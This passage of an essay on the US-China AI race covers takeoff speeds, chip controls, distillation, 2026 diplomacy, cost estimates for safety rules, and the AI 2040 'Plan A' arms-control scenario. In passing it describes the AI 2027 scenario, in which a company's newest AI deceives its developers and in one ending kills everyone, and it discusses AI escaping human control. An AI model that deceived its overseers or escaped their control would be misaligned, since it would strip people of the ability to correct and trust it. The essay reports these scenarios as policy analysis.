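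Kokotajlo still takes the danger of a decisive lead seriously, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner. In Axios' *First look* (2026) he argues for delaying superintelligence so that society "has more time to prepare". His group's plan would slow research and reduce any lead by spreading power across more companies and countries.

### Speed, chips and leaks

AI progress has clearly accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The length of the software tasks that AI can finish has been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, according to *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong about measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

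That tenfold growth can't be used as the speed in the lead-times-speed calculation, because finishing longer tasks isn't the same as doing ten years of weapons research in one. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI researchers are a closer measure. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites a speedup of about fourfold from Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview, and about twofold from METR's own work. Both estimates are self-reported and come with strong warnings. If they are right, and if progress speeds up as much as the researchers do, a six-month lead is now worth one to two years at the old pace. For a six-month lead to match the American lead over Iraq, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times faster.

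The size of America's lead is harder to estimate. Arbel and Tokson think that until OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, much of the lead came from access to chips and data and from the money to train the largest models. Aschenbrenner estimated that year that an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei gave a third to half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent chip from Nvidia, the American market leader. He thought China could make up for this by building more, since in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. But he admitted that nobody knew how many chips China could make. If it can't make enough, Kokotajlo's image of two identical cars doesn't fit this race. China would have less computing power, and if computing power determines how fast AI can improve itself, it would fall further behind.

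Leaks have helped China to keep up. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but the release showed every competitor that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Capabilities can also leak through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

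They also point out that V3, another DeepSeek model, repeatedly calls itself ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes. None of this shows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. But distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because it teaches a model what a stronger one can already do.

It also works only on models that the follower can use. OpenAI had put o1 on sale, so DeepSeek could learn from it that reasoning models worked. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give competitors nothing to distil and no hint of what was possible. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to do this. Such a company would lose revenue, and spies might still steal the model. But the four-month lag is evidence of how quickly a rival can follow a released product, and much weaker evidence of how quickly it could match a model kept secret.

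### Alexander's doubt about self-improvement

Arbel and Tokson also argue that, even without leaks, self-improvement gives a lasting lead only if each improvement makes the next one easier, whereas in technology each improvement usually makes the next one harder. They expect AI to run short of chips, factories and electricity, and competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Alexander had a similar reason for doubt in 2023, the shortage of computing power.

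So far, he has been right to doubt an overnight jump. AI already does much of the work of building AI, but no system has gone from human level to godlike powers overnight, and developers still compete for chips. His doubt is a weaker reason to expect gradual progress in general, because progress sped up while chips were still scarce. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which Arbel and Tokson trace to an algorithmic breakthrough.

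Alexander soon described something between the stealth bomber and the overnight jump. His Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compared this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. On Davidson's timetable, a country six months behind could have AI that had only just learned to do every human job when its rival's was halfway to being significantly superhuman. That gap might not be decisive, but it is much larger than the difference between two stealth bombers.

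The shortage of computing power also makes a lead harder to close, which Alexander didn't discuss. A rival can't get the chips it lacks by distilling the leader's chatbot, that is, by training its own model on the chatbot's answers.

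## How the race argument was used from 2023 to 2026

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Over the next four years, people in Washington came to use "winning" the AI race to mean two things. Biden's advisers wanted to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost every intellectual task, before China did. Much of the Trump administration wanted the rest of the world to buy American AI and build on it. Alexander's charge of inconsistency applies very differently to these two goals.

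### The race to AGI

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and colleagues into who promoted the race story. Its account starts in 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon found the announcement useful. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind.

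People outside the companies also promoted the race argument. Jason Matheny, whose work helped lead to the chip controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) After ChatGPT came out, many policymakers accepted that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever had it first dominate permanently. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI its first recommendation.

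Many people who believed all this also feared AGI, so they weren't inconsistent in the way Alexander complained about. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.

### The race for customers

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke it, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning the race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which covers everything from chips to applications. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and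 proposes to win it by exporting American technology, building data centres faster, buying more AI for the armed forces and removing regulations.

This kind of race could happen without a singularity, even if AI is only about as important as electricity. Profits from selling chips and models would still fund the next generation. Programmers who have learned to use one company's chips don't switch easily, and neither does a ministry that has built its records system around one country's models. The seller gains influence over technical standards and sometimes political power. Biden's chip controls are an example, since the United States could deny China advanced chips only because so much of the world depended on American designs. The theory also fits the history of electricity, in which wide use mattered more than invention.

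China is competing for the same customers. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). So Sacks can say, without contradicting himself, that AI is an ordinary technology and that the United States should try to win.

This argument doesn't give him a reason to refuse every safety rule, however large its benefits. Market share comes in degrees, and a country that buys Chinese models today can buy American ones in five years, though at some cost. A safety rule is worth having if it prevents more harm than the lost sales would cause. Rules for the few companies that train the largest models would probably lose America very few sales. A hospital in Brazil, for example, won't reject an American model just because its developer had to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

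In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2025), Alexander criticises a 2024 Colorado law that regulates users of AI. Schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess it every year for discrimination. He thinks such rules could frighten small organisations away from AI. If he is right, the race for customers is a good argument against Colorado's law. But the industry also invoked China to oppose a bill aimed at developers, California's SB 1047, which would have required them to test their most powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

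Sacks also wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips, so that China would have less reason to develop its own. This hasn't worked well so far. By November 2026 China could buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had ordered few because it was building up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The weak demand also means the sales probably hurt America's lead less than their opponents had feared. That same month the administration made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries, a policy closer to Biden's approach to the race than to Sacks's.

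### Which race is China in?

Chinese policy looks much more like the race for customers. China's main AI programme, the AI+ plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, but such cautious wording doesn't suggest that the government is staking everything on it.

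Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones. The Chinese government's spending and use of chips are harder to fake, and it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's scarce chips, which a state project to build AGI would need. Private investment is also much smaller than in America. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some of this restraint may be involuntary, since American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. This is good evidence that Beijing wasn't running a crash programme in early 2026, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with more chips.

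Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling. Companies profited from the story, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false. But the danger he describes is real. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai told Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, that the Action Plan's opening line made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

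Beijing's language changed later in 2026. In October Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said China and the United States should govern AI jointly and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

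These statements make cooperation more plausible, but they also weaken one reason for thinking that China won't race. In 2025 Alexander inferred that most Chinese leaders didn't believe in superintelligence, because they seemed relaxed about being a year or two behind. Leaders who come to believe in it have a new reason to hurry as well as to negotiate.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

In September 2026, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as Bolt reported in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026). Alexander had objected in 2023 to a very similar pair of views, that the race decides everything and that the technology is nothing to be afraid of. If Trump meant only that the winner will sell more and have a better army, he was consistent, but his slogan greatly exaggerated the point.

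Later that month he made an agreement that is hard to reconcile with it. After Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Nobody explained what would count as an incident. The two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Three days later China's foreign ministry was still calling it AI, at least in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

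Officials had already held a first conversation about AI during trade talks just before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House promised another by November. The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that it expected the next session to discuss which risks count as serious, what each side must report and how quickly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

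It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions. AsiaOne's account of his remarks doesn't mention a meeting of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still described the dialogue as set for November. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

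The dialogue is a modest achievement, and Bessent said American companies still needed to keep their lead. But governments don't set up emergency channels for ordinary commercial competition. Both governments now act as if AI could cause a disaster that neither wants, even if Trump's slogan excludes that possibility.

### Alexander's scenario and his arithmetic

In April 2025, Alexander, Kokotajlo and three other authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known story about an AI race. In this scenario, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, while China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. When OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them, they must decide whether to stop and lose much of their lead. In one ending they carry on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down and regain control of the AI,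 but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff lasts months, and the developers notice that something is wrong. It suggests that such a takeoff could be just as dangerous as an overnight one if competition leads the developers not to use the time they have. This is a better argument against racing than the one in the 2023 essay, because it doesn't depend on an overnight jump.

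In his late-2025 essay, Alexander accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks how much safety rules would slow America down. He estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. Testing a model for catastrophic abilities might cost $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, or about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that training the next big model might cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would raise the figure to about 1%. He allows another 1% for the rules that safety advocates want next, including outside audits and a way to track where chips are. Adding 2% to costs would reduce America's tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

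Selling chips to China would matter far more. Alexander cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. If the United States allowed the exports then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. His own exchange rate between computing power and time makes the difference easier to see:

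| | America's lead in computing power | Equivalent lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's starting point | 10 times | 12 to 24 months |
| After safety rules costing 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days less |
| If chip exports cut the lead to twofold | 2 times | 4 to 7 months |

The last row shows the level the lead would move toward over time, because the export estimate covers only chips added in one year. Even so, the comparison strongly undercuts the position of anyone who opposes safety tests because of China but supports selling China the chips. This would hold even if the estimated cost of safety rules were much too low. Ten rules that each added 10% to the original cost of training would double it, which would still leave a fivefold lead.

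The arithmetic is less convincing when applied to rules that take up time instead of money. A company's wealth wouldn't shorten a month's delay in training. The essay's argument also doesn't justify a pause that only American companies observed, because six months would use up a quarter to a half of the lead. Alexander replies that most advocates of a pause want China to stop too.

He adds that some safety rules could increase the US lead. Better security at data centres would keep out Chinese spies as well as contain a hostile AI, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. These are good reasons for those rules, but they don't apply to every safety rule.

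### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a successor to *AI 2027* that is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The project's announcement says that in the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. Alexander wrote some of the text, though less than he had for *AI 2027*, and he isn't one of the six named authors. He explains and defends the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

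The plan is an arms control deal for countries that expect each other to cheat. Very few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would take joint control of the supply. They would look for giant data centres and check sales records to find existing chips, and the project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could watch what the other was doing.

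From the early 2030s both countries let AI improve at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, they stop improving it and set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment under heavy guard. Around 2040, once they are very sure the AIs are aligned, they move on to superintelligence.

Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander also worries about going too slowly, because arms control treaties tend to collapse, better chips would make cheating easier, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could eventually build a dangerous AI with them. The project estimates that this would take more than ten years. The whole timetable depends on that estimate, and a few important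 discoveries about how to train AI with less computing power could make the actual time considerably shorter.

Plan A also drops the 2023 essay's comparison with stealth bombers. Alexander now accepts that a lead could be decisive without an overnight jump. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, he points out, after ten years America's would be nine times larger relative to China's, and America could crush China. The two countries therefore have to monitor each other's economic growth as well as their data centres.

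China would have reason to sign the deal, because it shares America's fears and is behind, so an enforced agreement to stay level would suit it. The deal is harder to justify in Washington, because America would be giving up a lead of a year or two. That makes sense only for a president who thinks that superintelligence might escape everyone's control, and who can't slow down alone without letting China catch up. The scenario simply assumes a wise American government. The real one was worried that even a dialogue might turn into global governance, so it was far from accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

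### Does it matter who wins after all?

In 2023 Alexander thought it hardly mattered whether Xi, Biden or Zuckerberg controlled a singularity. In 2025 he wrote that people who understand superintelligence feel "a natural reluctance to let it fall into the hands of dictators". He was addressing people who cared about beating China, so he had an obvious reason to stress what he had in common with them.

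The two statements support compatible policies. In 2023 he claimed that who rules matters much less than whether humanity survives, and someone can prefer a democratic winner without accepting a higher risk of extinction to get one. In the hypothetical example from the 2023 argument, racing was worthwhile only if a future under the rival was worth less than about 62% as much as a future under one's own side. Someone who valued the rival's future at 80% would be reluctant to let the rival win but would still refuse to race.

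Alexander's earlier and later reasons are harder to reconcile. He had argued that Xi would have no motive for cruelty once he was too rich to need anything and too powerful to fear a revolt. If that were true, there would be little cause for reluctance. By 2026 Alexander was describing Plan A as a way to prevent two disasters, the end of the world and "permanent techno-oligarchy", and an American oligarchy would count as well as a Chinese one. He seems to have changed his mind about rulers whom nobody can remove.

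Plan A is meant to prevent such a ruler on either side. After 2040, the leaders of both countries would still make everyday decisions, but aligned AI would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to help either leader carry out a coup.
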